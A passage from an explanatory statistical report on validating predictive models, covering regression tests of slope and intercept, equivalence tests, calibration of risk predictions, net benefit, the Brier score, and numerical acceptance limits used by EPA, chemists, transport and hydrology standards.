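Scatter makes a bad model more likely to pass, because it increases the standard error of the slope. Mitchell (1997) raised this objection in *Misuse of regression for empirical validation of models*, and McPhee and Walmsley summarize it. Suppose each outcome in the five pairs lay 4.2 times as far from the fitted line, on the same side. The slope would still be 0.48 and the intercept 20.6, but F would fall from 165 to 9.3, just below the critical value of 9.55. The model would pass even though its root mean squared error would have risen from 8.9 to 9.6.

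A large sample has the opposite effect. For the 80 steers in McPhee and Walmsley's study, the slope was 0.78 with a p-value of 0.03, so the BeefSpecs model failed at the 5% level and passed at the 1% level they had chosen. Removing both the wrong slope and the bias would have reduced the root mean squared error only from 1.72 mm to 1.67 mm. If the same pattern had appeared in samples of other sizes, the test would have given quite different verdicts:

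| Steers | Slope | t for a slope of one | Verdict at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.78 | −1.0 | Pass |
| 80 | 0.78 | −2.2 | Fail |
| 800 | 0.78 | −6.9 | Fail |

I calculated the t values from the published summary statistics. The model is equally accurate in every row, and the 0.05 mm is too small for a farmer to notice.

An equivalence test moves the burden of proof onto the model. The researcher starts from the hypothesis that the model's error exceeds a stated tolerance, and accepts the model only if the data reject that hypothesis. Andrew Robinson and Robert Froese proposed this for model validation in 2004, and a year later Robinson, Remko Duursma and John Marshall extended it to the slope and intercept of a regression. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval and checks that all of it lies within the tolerance, which gives a test at the 5% level. Scarce or noisy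 data widen the interval, so they make the model harder to accept. McPhee and Walmsley mention a similar 1990 proposal for water-quality models, a one-sided test that the average error is below a specified value.

For the BeefSpecs model, the 90% interval is −0.26 to 0.38 mm for the bias and 0.61 to 0.95 for the slope (own arithmetic). The data therefore show that the bias is within a tolerance of half a millimetre, but not that the slope is within 0.25 of one.

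Equivalence tests need more data. Even if the true slope were exactly one, a model would need about 115 steers to have an 80% chance of passing with that tolerance (own arithmetic). Someone also has to choose the tolerance, preferably before seeing the results, because almost any model will pass if the tolerance is wide enough. A tolerance for the slope is especially hard to justify, because the harm from a wrong slope depends on how widely the predictions vary. A tolerance in the units of the outcome is easier to relate to a decision.

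### Measures without a fitted line

Mitchell also objected that validation concerns the gaps between predictions and outcomes, so the fitted line is irrelevant, and that nobody intends to predict from it. This objection goes too far, because anyone who recalibrates a model does predict from the line. McPhee and Walmsley largely agree with Mitchell but still recommend splitting the squared error into bias, slope and scatter, because these parts add up to the total error.

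The objection is stronger when the F-test is used as an overall verdict on a model. Analla (1998), in *Model validation through the linear regression fit to actual versus predicted values*, notes that the test ignores the remaining lack of fit and cannot identify the best of several models, and recommends comparing mean squared errors instead. In Gneiting and Resin's butterfly example, the ridge regression and the null model were both well calibrated, but the ridge regression had the lower mean squared error (0.224, compared with 0.262).

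Mitchell instead proposed counting how many errors fall within an acceptable range, as McPhee and Walmsley did with their 1.5 mm limits. This method is easy to explain, but it counts a miss of 1.6 mm the same as a miss of 10 mm.

Bland and Altman's limits of agreement turn the question round, giving the range that should contain about 95% of the errors:

$$\text{bias} \pm 1.96 \times \text{standard deviation of the errors}$$

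For the five pairs, the limits are 5 ± 1.96 × 8.3, or about −11 and 21. The model is therefore not good enough for a user who can tolerate errors of up to 10 in either direction. However, the limits are uncertain in a small sample. With five pairs, a 95% confidence interval for the lower limit runs from about −29 to 7. The method also assumes that the errors are roughly normal, with the same average and spread at every level. In the five pairs, the errors fall steadily from 16 to −6, so the limits are too low for small predictions and too high for large ones.

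Plotting the errors reveals such a trend, and for forecasts it is better to plot them against the predictions than against the average of prediction and outcome. Bland and Altman used the average when comparing two instruments, plotting the difference between the readings against their average. Since the average is half the sum, fitting a line to that plot amounts to Kleijnen and colleagues' test, and it too would make an efficient forecast look faulty.

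Lin's concordance coefficient, which Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989, measures agreement with the identity line on the same scale as a correlation:

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\,r\,s_o s_p}{s_o^2 + s_p^2 + \text{bias}^2}$$

The concordance correlation coefficient equals one only when every prediction equals its outcome, and errors of level or scale pull it towards zero. McPhee and Walmsley's three versions of the steer data have the same r², but their concordance is 0.65 with the outcomes as measured, 0.30 with 3 mm added, and −0.65 with the outcomes flipped (own calculation).

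For the five pairs the concordance is 0.71, which is fairly high even though the model did worse than predicting 30 every time. Like r, concordance rises when the cases are more varied. It can also be higher for the worse of two forecasts. An efficient, unbiased forecast that correlates at 0.6 with the outcomes has a concordance of 0.53. If the forecaster exaggerates the predictions until they vary as much as the outcomes, the concordance rises to 0.60, but the mean squared error also rises, from 64% to 80% of the variance of the outcomes (own arithmetic). Concordance is better suited to comparing two instruments that should give the same reading than to judging forecasts of something partly unpredictable.

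### Noise in the predictions

Random noise in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens the fitted line, an effect known as regression dilution. If $s_t^2$ is the variance of the noise-free predictions and $s_u^2$ the variance of the noise, the slope shrinks by the factor

$$\frac{s_t^2}{s_t^2 + s_u^2}$$

Suppose that, with perfect rainfall data, a river model's predictions would have a standard deviation of 10 and the slope would be one. If rain gauge errors add noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the predictions, the slope falls to 100/125, or 0.8 (own arithmetic). Noise in the measured outcomes does not bias the slope in this way, but it adds scatter, which lowers r² and makes the test less able to detect a fault.

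Whether to correct for dilution depends on how the slope will be used. If the same rain gauges will stay in use, the uncorrected slope of 0.8 is the right one for recalibration, because it describes the predictions users will actually get. The corrected slope is needed to judge whether the model's equations are sound, or when better gauges are about to replace the old ones.

Deming regression estimates that second slope by allowing for error in both variables. It requires the ratio $\delta$ of the error variance in the outcomes to the error variance in the predictions:

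$$b_D = \frac{s_o^2 - \delta s_p^2 + \sqrt{(s_o^2 - \delta s_p^2)^2 + 4\delta r^2 s_o^2 s_p^2}}{2\,r\,s_o s_p}$$

The estimated slope can depend heavily on this ratio. For the steers, it is 0.78 if all the error is in the outcomes, 1.30 if the error variances are equal, and 1.81 if all the error is in the predictions (own arithmetic). The same data could therefore suggest that the model's predictions vary too much or too little. Repeated measurements of the same steers would help to estimate the ratio but would not capture all the error, because "error" here includes anything that keeps a pair off the underlying line. Differences between steers that no model could foresee therefore also count as error in the outcomes.

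### Errors that overlap in time

The standard tests treat each error as independent evidence. Suppose an economist forecasts growth over the coming year and issues a new forecast every quarter. An unexpected recession in one quarter will then affect the errors of four forecasts in a row. Even an ideal forecaster will have correlated errors here, so correlation between neighbouring errors is not by itself a sign of a bad model.

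If each quarter brings an independent surprise of the same typical size, the variance of the average error is about four times what the usual formula gives. Forty quarterly forecasts then provide about as much information about bias as ten independent ones, and a test at the 5% level will reject an unbiased forecaster about one time in three (own arithmetic). Removing the shared trend from the data does not solve this problem, because it arises even when the outcomes have no trend.

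The economist could test only one forecast a year, which removes the overlap but discards three-quarters of the data. The economist could also keep all the forecasts and widen the standard errors to account for the estimated correlation between neighbouring errors, as Whitney Newey and Kenneth West proposed in 1987. In a short series these estimates are unreliable and usually too low, so the test still rejects too often. Kleijnen and colleagues avoided this problem by restarting their warehouse with the same stock every year and counting the year's total cost as one observation. This left ten observations from 3,650 simulated days.

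### Extreme cases and curves

A single extreme case can determine the result. Suppose the model behind the five pairs also made a sixth prediction of 150, and the outcome was 150. The slope rises from 0.48 to 0.92 and F falls from 165 to 1.7 (own arithmetic). This is far below the critical value of 6.94, so the model now passes, even though its first five predictions are no better. The sixth pair lies so far from the others that the fitted line has to pass close to it.

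A researcher can find the problem by refitting the line with each case left out in turn, since removing the sixth pair brings the slope back to 0.48. But refitting can't show whether the extreme case is a recording error or the kind of flood the model was built to predict. With only one such case, the data can't show whether the model is reliable at that level, so more cases are needed between 50 and 150.

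A straight line can also miss errors that follow a curve. Here are five more invented pairs:

| Predicted | Observed | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 6 |
| 20 | 17 | −3 |
| 30 | 24 | −6 |
| 40 | 37 | −3 |
| 50 | 56 | 6 |

The best-fitting straight line has a slope of exactly one and an intercept of zero. The bias is zero, F is zero, and r is 0.94, yet every prediction is wrong by 3 to 6 (own arithmetic). The model predicts too low at both ends and too high in the middle.

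A reliability diagram that doesn't assume a straight line can show this. Gneiting and Resin plot the recalibrated value from isotonic regression against each original prediction. They also divide miscalibration into an unconditional part, which for averages is the squared bias, and a conditional part, which remains after adding the best constant to every prediction. For the curved pairs, the unconditional part is zero and the conditional part is 25.2, which is all of the mean squared error. Gneiting and Resin suggest taking the square root of miscalibration to express it in the units of the outcome, which here gives 5.0.

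With so few pairs, pure noise could have produced errors in the same order, and so the same diagram and the same figure of 5.0. Gneiting and Resin therefore add bands that show how far the diagram of a calibrated forecast would stray from the diagonal by chance. To draw them, they reshuffle the errors among the predictions, which assumes that the size of an error does not depend on the prediction. They call this method crude and encourage others to improve on it. Their demonstrations use samples of 400 pairs.

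The method also assumes that the average outcome never falls as the prediction rises. Where it does fall, the diagram shows a flat stretch. For the flipped steer data, the diagram would be nearly flat throughout, so it would show only that the model is useless as it stands. A plain scatter plot would also show that reversing the model's ranking would make it useful.

### Calibrated forecasts with little information

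A forecast with very little discrimination can still pass the regression test, even with plenty of data. Suppose the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, a forecaster's predictions have a standard deviation of 1, and regressing outcomes on predictions gives a slope of one and an intercept of zero. The forecaster's root mean squared error is 9.95, compared with 10 for someone who always predicts the long-run average (own arithmetic).

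Goldstein, Han and colleagues (2021) show in *X-CAL* that the same applies to models that predict the time until an event such as a patient's death or discharge from hospital. A model that gives every patient the whole population's survival curve meets their condition for perfect calibration.

Davis (2014), in *Verification of Internal Risk Measure Estimates*, describes a more extreme case, which he credits to Hajo Holzmann and Matthias Eulert. Banks forecast a loss that they expect to exceed on only 5% of days. A "nonsense" forecaster could name an enormous loss on 95 of every 100 days, and on the other five a level so low that the actual result is almost certain to exceed it. The result then exceeds the forecast on almost exactly 5% of days, the intended rate. If the forecaster picks the five days at random, the excesses are also independent of each other, so the forecasts pass both the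 frequency test and a test for clustering, although they are barely related to the market.

To expose such a forecaster, Davis compares average scores. For a forecast $q$ of the level that outcomes should stay below with probability $\beta$, and an actual outcome $y$, the score is

$$S = q + \frac{\max(y-q,\,0)}{1-\beta}$$

Lower scores are better. A needlessly high forecast raises the first term, and a forecast that is too low raises the second whenever the outcome exceeds it. Davis tested the score on weekly returns of the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, with $\beta$ set to 90%. The nonsense forecaster alternated between +6% and −6%, close to the extremes of the data. Over a moving window of 500 weeks, a simple forecasting algorithm scored consistently and clearly better than the nonsense forecaster.

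If weekly returns were normal with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2.5%, the nonsense forecaster would score about 11 on average, in percentage points, while someone who gave the correct constant level every week would score 4.4 (own arithmetic). Davis warns that the comparison has no rigorous justification without further assumptions about the data. A score of 4.4 also means little without a simple rule's score on the same weeks for comparison.

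Gneiting and Resin make this kind of comparison for the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, using the long-run distribution of the outcomes as the naive baseline. The forecasts were only slightly miscalibrated one quarter ahead. As the horizon lengthened, miscalibration generally grew and discrimination fell, and from four quarters ahead the forecasts did worse than the baseline.

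## How is a predicted probability tested?

Many models predict a probability, such as a 10% chance that a patient will have a heart attack within ten years. The outcome is either yes or no, which statisticians code as 1 or 0. A single heart attack does not show that the 10% was wrong, because about one in ten such patients would have one if the prediction were correct. Researchers therefore have to compare the stated probabilities with how often the event happened across many cases.

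A linear regression of outcomes on predictions can still give a rough check, but a straight line can run below 0 or above 1, where no probability can lie. In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed a regression that avoids this:

$$\text{logit}\big(P(o_i = 1)\big) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p_i), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and a probability of 20% has odds of 1 to 4. The ideal values are again an intercept of zero and a slope of one. Without the logarithms, the equation is

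$$\text{actual odds} = e^a \times (\text{stated odds})^b$$

If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 0.5, the actual odds are the square root of the stated odds. A stated 1% has odds of 1 to 99, and the square root of 1/99 is about 1/10, so the event happens about 9% of the time. Events given a 99% probability happen about 91% of the time, and a stated 50% is correct. A slope below 1 therefore means that the stated probabilities are too close to 0 and 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, name overfitting as a common cause, since a model that is too complex for its data fits noise, which makes its predictions too extreme.

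### Two intercepts

The logit of 50% is zero, so an intercept fitted together with the slope describes cases with a stated probability of 50%, which the data may not contain. To test whether the stated probabilities are too high or too low on average, researchers fix the slope at one and estimate only the intercept, a check known as calibration-in-the-large. The estimate is the constant that must be added to every stated logit to make the average probability match the event rate.

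The two intercepts can differ widely. Suppose a model with $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$ predicts a risk of 1% for half of its patients and 10% for the rest. The actual risks are 9% and 25%, so 17% of patients have the event, compared with an average predicted risk of 5.5%. The intercept is 0 when fitted jointly with the slope, but 1.37 when the slope is fixed at 1. The second value correctly shows that the predictions are far too low on average (own arithmetic).

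A positive intercept means that the event happens more often than predicted. However, *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* interprets a positive intercept the opposite way, as overestimation.

*Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (Sadatsafavi and Petkau, 2024) describes a likelihood-ratio test of whether $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ both hold. The test compares how probable the actual outcomes are under the fitted line with how probable they are under the stated probabilities. It is the counterpart of the joint F-test for quantities.

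### The area under the ROC curve

The usual measure of discrimination for yes-or-no outcomes is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each threshold from 0 to 1, the curve plots the share of cases with the event that have predictions above the threshold against the same share for cases without the event. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for random guesses and 1 for a perfect ranking.

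This area is the counterpart of the correlation coefficient, but it depends only on the order of the predictions, so the model that predicts 1% when the risk is 9% has the same area as a corrected version that predicts 9%.

Like the correlation, the area depends on which cases the researcher compares. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. This software scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers first used one score per hospital stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for the others, the highest score of the whole stay. The area was 0.86.

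Because staff do not know in advance which eight hours will matter, Tuttle and colleagues also checked every hour whether the highest recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The area under the curve fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. When they simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the area fell to 0.53.

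A hospital cannot choose its alert threshold from a high area alone. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. By then, 731 hospitals were using it. The area for whole visits ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in one system to 37 in another, and only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis. The score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a probability, as Tuttle and colleagues point out, so each hospital has to find its threshold from local data.

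### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | Condition | Check | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average stated probability equals the event rate | Compare the two | Enough events to estimate the overall rate |
| Weak | The intercept is zero and the slope is one | Fit the logistic line | Defensible as the only check in a small dataset |
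| Moderate | Among cases with a stated risk of 10%, 10% have the event, and likewise for every other stated risk | Draw a smooth curve of outcomes against predictions | A suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without |
| Strong | The stated risk is right for every combination of predictor values | Compare risks within every subgroup | Many cases of every combination, which is unrealistic |

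A model can pass the weak test and fail the moderate one if its errors follow a curve, as in the second set of invented pairs above. A model can also be moderately but not strongly calibrated. Suppose it predicts a 10% risk for everyone in a population with equal numbers of men, whose risk is 5%, and women, whose risk is 15%. The prediction matches the overall rate, since 10% of the population have the event. But a doctor who used the model to treat anyone above 12% would treat no women, although every woman's true risk is above that threshold.

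The moderate level is harder to test because few cases share the same stated probability. The traditional Hosmer–Lemeshow test sorts cases into groups, usually ten of equal size, and compares expected with actual events in each. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because the grouping is arbitrary, the test often misses real faults, and its p-value does not show which way the model errs.

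Sadatsafavi and Petkau avoid grouping. They order the cases by predicted risk and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction. For a calibrated model, the total wanders randomly around zero. If it climbs steadily over some range, the model's predictions there are too low. Their test combines the final total, which reflects mean calibration, with the largest departure along the way. In their simulations, the p-values were acceptably accurate with about 40 events when 15% of cases had the event, and with about 72 when half did. With that many events, the false alarm rate stays near the intended 5%, but the test may still miss a real fault.

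### A heart disease model in new patients

Van Calster and colleagues report how a model for diagnosing obstructed coronary arteries in patients with chest pain performed outside the hospitals where it was developed. The model was developed on data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. It was then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria, 44% of whom had it. In the test, the area under the ROC curve was 0.69, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63.

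Van Calster and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of calibration-in-the-large, so the actual odds were about 35% of the stated odds overall. If the stated logits were roughly normally distributed, the average stated risk was about 65%, and a stated risk of 90% corresponded to an actual risk of about 66%. A stated risk of 10% was nearly right, because the low slope offset the negative intercept there (own arithmetic). The disease was more common in Innsbruck than in the development data, which would normally make a model predict too low, so the difference in prevalence cannot explain the overestimate. Re-estimating the coefficients improved the calibration.

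Calibration can also get worse while the ranking stays fairly accurate. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (Gehringer, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from rheumatoid arthritis. Part of the model predicts whether a patient on the drug methotrexate will reach low disease activity within six months. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.72 in the development data to 0.68 in a new set of patients. The slope fell from 1.01 to 0.78, and the intercept rose from 0.00 to 0.53, so the model underestimated the new patients' chance of success. As with least squares, the fitting guarantees an intercept of zero in the development data.

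### Net benefit

To find out whether miscalibration matters, a researcher has to consider what users will do with the probabilities. Suppose a doctor treats everyone whose stated risk is at least $t$. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a measure of the result in 2006:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

True positives are treated patients who would have had the event, and false positives are treated patients who would not. The weight $t/(1-t)$ comes from the threshold. A doctor who is undecided about treating a patient with a 20% risk accepts four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts as a quarter of a necessary one. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero.

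In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 600 have a 2% risk of an event, 300 have a 10% risk and 100 have a 40% risk, so on average 82 will have the event. One model predicts these risks correctly. A second triples the odds, giving risks of 6%, 25% and 67%, and a third divides the odds by three, giving 0.7%, 3.6% and 18%. All three rank the patients identically, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. The table shows each model's net benefit per 1,000 patients at two thresholds (own arithmetic).

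| Policy | Threshold 20% | Threshold 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 25.0 | 56.3 |
| Model with tripled odds | −12.5 | 43.8 |
| Model with odds divided by three | 0 | 37.5 |
| Treat everyone | −147.5 | 43.8 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

At the 20% threshold, a doctor using the model with tripled odds also treats the 300 patients whose true risk is 10%. This helps 30 of them and treats the other 270 needlessly, which counts as a loss of 67.5. The doctor would do better to treat no one. At the 4% threshold, a doctor using the model with odds divided by three leaves the same 300 patients untreated and would do better to treat everyone.

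The tripled odds correspond to an intercept of −1.10 with a slope of one, close to the intercept in Innsbruck, so this is not an extreme error. Adding −1.10 to every stated logit would remove it. But the harm depends on the threshold, and researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of thresholds users might reasonably choose.

Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients. The areas under the ROC curve were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham 206. A health service that chose the model with the larger area would therefore have selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

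### What the medical guidelines ask for

Researchers still often leave out calibration. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, notes that reviews of machine learning models across medicine have repeatedly found calibration to be the measure most often omitted.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a clinical prediction model should report. Researchers should justify the sample size, name every performance measure and plot they use, and report the model's performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. They should also describe any recalibration and how the model performed afterwards. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can follow it fully and still describe a poor model.

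*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging quality, 18 of them about how researchers evaluated the model. These include whether the researchers assessed performance appropriately (for example, through calibration, discrimination and net benefit), whether the sample was large enough, whether they relied only on the data used to build the model, and whether any of those data leaked into the test set. None of the 34 questions sets a slope or intercept that a model must reach, whereas some other fields set numerical limits.

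### The Brier score

People who forecast elections or wars also state probabilities, and researchers often grade them with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared error with outcomes coded as 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. Murphy's 1973 decomposition therefore applies to it. Let $n_k$ be the number of questions on which the forecaster stated probability $p_k$, and $\bar o_k$ the share of those events that happened:

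$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term is the miscalibration described earlier, so zero is ideal. Resolution is another name for discrimination in Murphy's sense, and higher is better. Philip Tetlock used both in his study of political experts, published in 2005.

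Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. A cautious forecaster who says 30% every time has perfect calibration and no resolution, and scores 0.21. A bolder forecaster says 5% for 60 of the events, of which 6 happen, and 90% for the other 40, of which 24 happen. The bolder forecaster is overconfident but still scores better, at 0.0375 (calibration error) − 0.06 (resolution) + 0.21 (uncertainty) = 0.1875. Rounding the bolder forecasts to 0% and 100% would leave the resolution unchanged but raise the score to 0.22, worse than the cautious forecaster's. Recalibrating them to the observed rates, 10% and 60%, would lower it to 0.15 (own arithmetic).

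With few questions, chance alone makes a forecaster look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 50% on ten questions, the squared gap between 50% and the share of events that happen will still average 0.025. The score is also insensitive to errors about rare events. Saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% raises the expected score by only 0.00008 (own arithmetic), although the stated risk is a tenth of the true risk. Someone deciding whether to guard against a rare disaster would learn more from the ratio of actual to predicted events, if there were enough events to estimate it.

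## What limits do other fields set before a model may be used?

Unlike the medical guidelines, standards in several other fields set numerical limits, either in law or as published advice.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has binding limits for instruments that measure PM2.5, airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. The limits are in *Ambient Air Monitoring Reference and Equivalent Methods*, part of the online code of US federal regulations (eCFR). The tests used on forecasting models also apply to these instruments, because their readings take the place of a reference measurement. In 2021 EPA added voluntary targets for low-cost sensors.

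In chemistry, Alexander Golbraikh and Alexander Tropsha proposed criteria in 2002 for models that predict a compound's biological activity from its structure. The UK Department for Transport's Transport Analysis Guidance (TAG) covers road traffic models. Guideline 14 from ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, covers simulations of a building's energy use. Daniel Moriasi and colleagues published limits for models of river catchments in 2007, and he and others revised them in 2015.

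| Standard | What is compared | Correlation | Slope | Intercept, bias or size of error | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, continuous PM2.5 monitors | New monitor and reference samplers | r at least 0.93 to 0.95, depending on the range of the data | 0.90 to 1.10 | Intercept within ±2.0 µg/m³, and tighter for some slopes | Binding |
| EPA, low-cost PM2.5 sensors | Sensor and reference monitor | r² at least 0.70 | 0.65 to 1.35 | Intercept within ±5 µg/m³ | Voluntary |
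| Golbraikh and Tropsha | Predicted and measured activity of new compounds | r² above 0.6 | 0.85 to 1.15, for a line through the origin | No separate limit | Academic proposal |
| TAG, trip matrices | Trips between zones before and after adjustment to traffic counts | r² above 0.95 | 0.98 to 1.02 | Intercept near zero | Government guidance |
| TAG, traffic flows | Modelled and counted vehicles on each road | None | None | Within 15% on more than 85% of medium-flow roads | Government guidance |
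| ASHRAE Guideline 14, monthly data | Simulated and metered energy use | None | None | Bias within ±5%, root mean squared error up to 15% of the average | Voluntary unless a contract adopts it |
| Moriasi and colleagues, 2007 | Simulated and measured monthly river flow | None | None | Bias within ±25%, error-based R² above 0.5 | Academic proposal |
| Moriasi and colleagues, 2015 | Simulated and measured river flow | r² above 0.6 | None | Bias within ±15%, error-based R² above 0.5 | Academic proposal |

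### Why air monitors have three limits

To get a continuous PM2.5 monitor approved, the manufacturer runs three units beside three reference samplers, which draw air through a filter for about 24 hours so that a laboratory can weigh the particles. The manufacturer needs at least 23 valid days from each of five test campaigns, spread across four sites. Two campaigns, one in summer and one in winter, take place at a site in California's Central Valley or the Los Angeles basin. The other three take place in a cold western city in winter, a midwestern city in winter, and the northeast or mid-Atlantic region in summer. The monitor must pass separately at each site.

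The manufacturer regresses the monitor's readings on the reference values, the reverse of the usual direction in this report. This direction suits an instrument, whose readings should on average match the true concentration at every level. The choice of axes also matters less here than for forecasts, because the required correlation is so high.

Regulators compare average readings with a legal limit on pollution, so an error near that limit can lead them to the wrong decision about a whole area. In the preamble to the proposed rule, EPA's *Revisions to Ambient Air Monitoring Regulations* (2006), the agency calls the slope and intercept the most critical measures for getting these decisions right. Because a high slope can offset a low intercept, EPA made the permitted intercept $a$ depend on the slope $b$. For continuous PM2.5 monitors the limits are

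$$15.05 - 17.32\,b \;\le\; a \;\le\; 15.05 - 13.20\,b, \qquad -2.0 \le a \le 2.0$$

Rearranging the terms explains the constants. The upper limit is the same as $a + 13.20\,b \le 15.05$, so the monitor may read at most 15.05 when the true concentration is 13.20 µg/m³. It must read at least 15.05 when the true concentration is 17.32. The annual standard in 2006 was 15 µg/m³, and an average of 15.05 counted as a violation after rounding. An approved monitor could therefore misclassify an area only if the area's true average was between 13.20 and 17.32 (own arithmetic).

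EPA (2006) tightened the proposed range to fixed limits of ±2.0 in its final rule after several commenters objected that the range, though suitable for decisions near the standard, allowed too much bias for researchers measuring much cleaner air. But the agency warned that a large intercept does not necessarily mean large errors in clean air, because the tests do not require measurements at very low concentrations and the intercept is an extrapolation.

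A monitor can meet the slope and intercept limits and still be wrong for months at a time. Suppose it reads 20% too high all winter and 20% too low all summer, and concentrations are similar in both seasons. The errors cancel in the pooled data, so the slope is one and the intercept is zero. But they scatter the points around the line, which lowers the correlation to about 0.91 if the standard deviation of the concentrations is half their average. The minimum correlation allowed in that case is 0.95, so the monitor fails (own arithmetic).

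Some commenters doubted that the correlation limit was enough to catch a seasonal bias, and EPA replied that it should be. That is only partly right, because a monitor with errors of 10% instead of 20% has a correlation of 0.98 and passes. EPA's other safeguard works better for errors between 10% and 20%. Only the California site pools data from two seasons, so a monitor that reads 15% too high in winter will fail at the two winter-only sites, with a slope of about 1.15 (own arithmetic).

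A wide range of concentrations raises the correlation, r, so EPA varies the minimum r with the ratio of the concentrations' standard deviation to their average. The minimum is 0.93 for ratios up to 0.4, rises steadily to 0.95 at a ratio of 0.5, and stays there for higher ratios. EPA did this to avoid failing a good monitor only because concentrations varied little during the test.

### Why "Beware of q²!" added slope limits

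Chemists used to judge their models mainly by q², the error-based R² when each compound is left out in turn and predicted from the rest. Many took a q² above 0.5 as proof that a model could predict the activity of new compounds. In *Beware of q²!*, Golbraikh and Tropsha built many models on several sets of compounds and used each to predict compounds kept out of the modelling altogether. They found no correlation between q² and accuracy on the new compounds, and concluded that a high q² was necessary but not sufficient for accurate prediction.

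They therefore required a test on new compounds. A high correlation there would still allow errors of level and scale, so they added a condition on the slope of a line forced through the origin:

$$k = \frac{\sum_i o_i p_i}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The slope of the line through the origin must be between 0.85 and 1.15, and that line must fit nearly as well as the best line with an intercept. Specifically, $(r^2 - r_0^2)/r^2$ must be below 0.1, where $r_0^2$ is the error-based R² of the line through the origin. The modeller can do both calculations with the axes either way round, and the model needs to pass only one way.

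The five invented pairs show why the slope limit needs the second condition. Their ordinary slope is 0.48, but $k$ is 1.04, well within the limits. This is because a line through the origin has to pass near the middle of the data, so its slope mostly reflects the average level. The pairs fail the second condition, since $r^2$ is 0.98 and $r_0^2$ is −0.66. They also fail it with the axes swapped, when $r_0^2$ is 0.66 (own arithmetic).

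These limits still allow large errors. Chemists usually express activity on a logarithmic scale, where one unit is a tenfold difference in concentration. If every measured activity is exactly 1.15 times the prediction, the model passes every condition on new compounds. But where it predicts 7, the measured activity is 8.05, an 11-fold error in concentration. If the measured activities average 8 with a standard deviation of one unit, the model's error-based R² is about −0.1, so predicting the average activity for every compound would be more accurate (own arithmetic).

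In 2015 Tropsha himself, with David Alexander and David Winkler, identified statistical shortcomings in these criteria. They recommended a simpler assessment that uses the error-based R² for new compounds and the root mean squared error.

### Nash–Sutcliffe and Kling–Gupta efficiency

Hydrologists combine correlation, variability and bias in a single score. The older one is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which J. E. Nash and J. V. Sutcliffe proposed in 1970. It is the error-based R² under another name, and McPhee and Walmsley use it for their steers as "modelling efficiency". With $\alpha = s_p/s_o$ for the ratio of the standard deviations, Murphy's formula for skill simplifies to

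$$\text{NSE} = 2\alpha r - \alpha^2 - \left(\frac{\text{bias}}{s_o}\right)^2$$

Hoshin Gupta, Harald Kling and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that this formula rewards a model for varying too little. For a given correlation, NSE is highest when $\alpha = r$, so a hydrologist who tunes a model to maximize NSE will tend to get simulated floods that are too small and droughts that are too mild. They proposed a score that gives each component its own target:

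$$\text{KGE} = 1 - \sqrt{(r-1)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + (\beta-1)^2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\bar p}{\bar o}$$

The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) is 1 when the correlation is perfect and the predictions have the same spread and average as the outcomes. The square root is the distance from that ideal point. The two scores can disagree about which model is better (own arithmetic):

| Predictions | r | α | β | NSE | KGE |
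|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient forecast | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Same forecast, exaggerated to match the outcomes' spread | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
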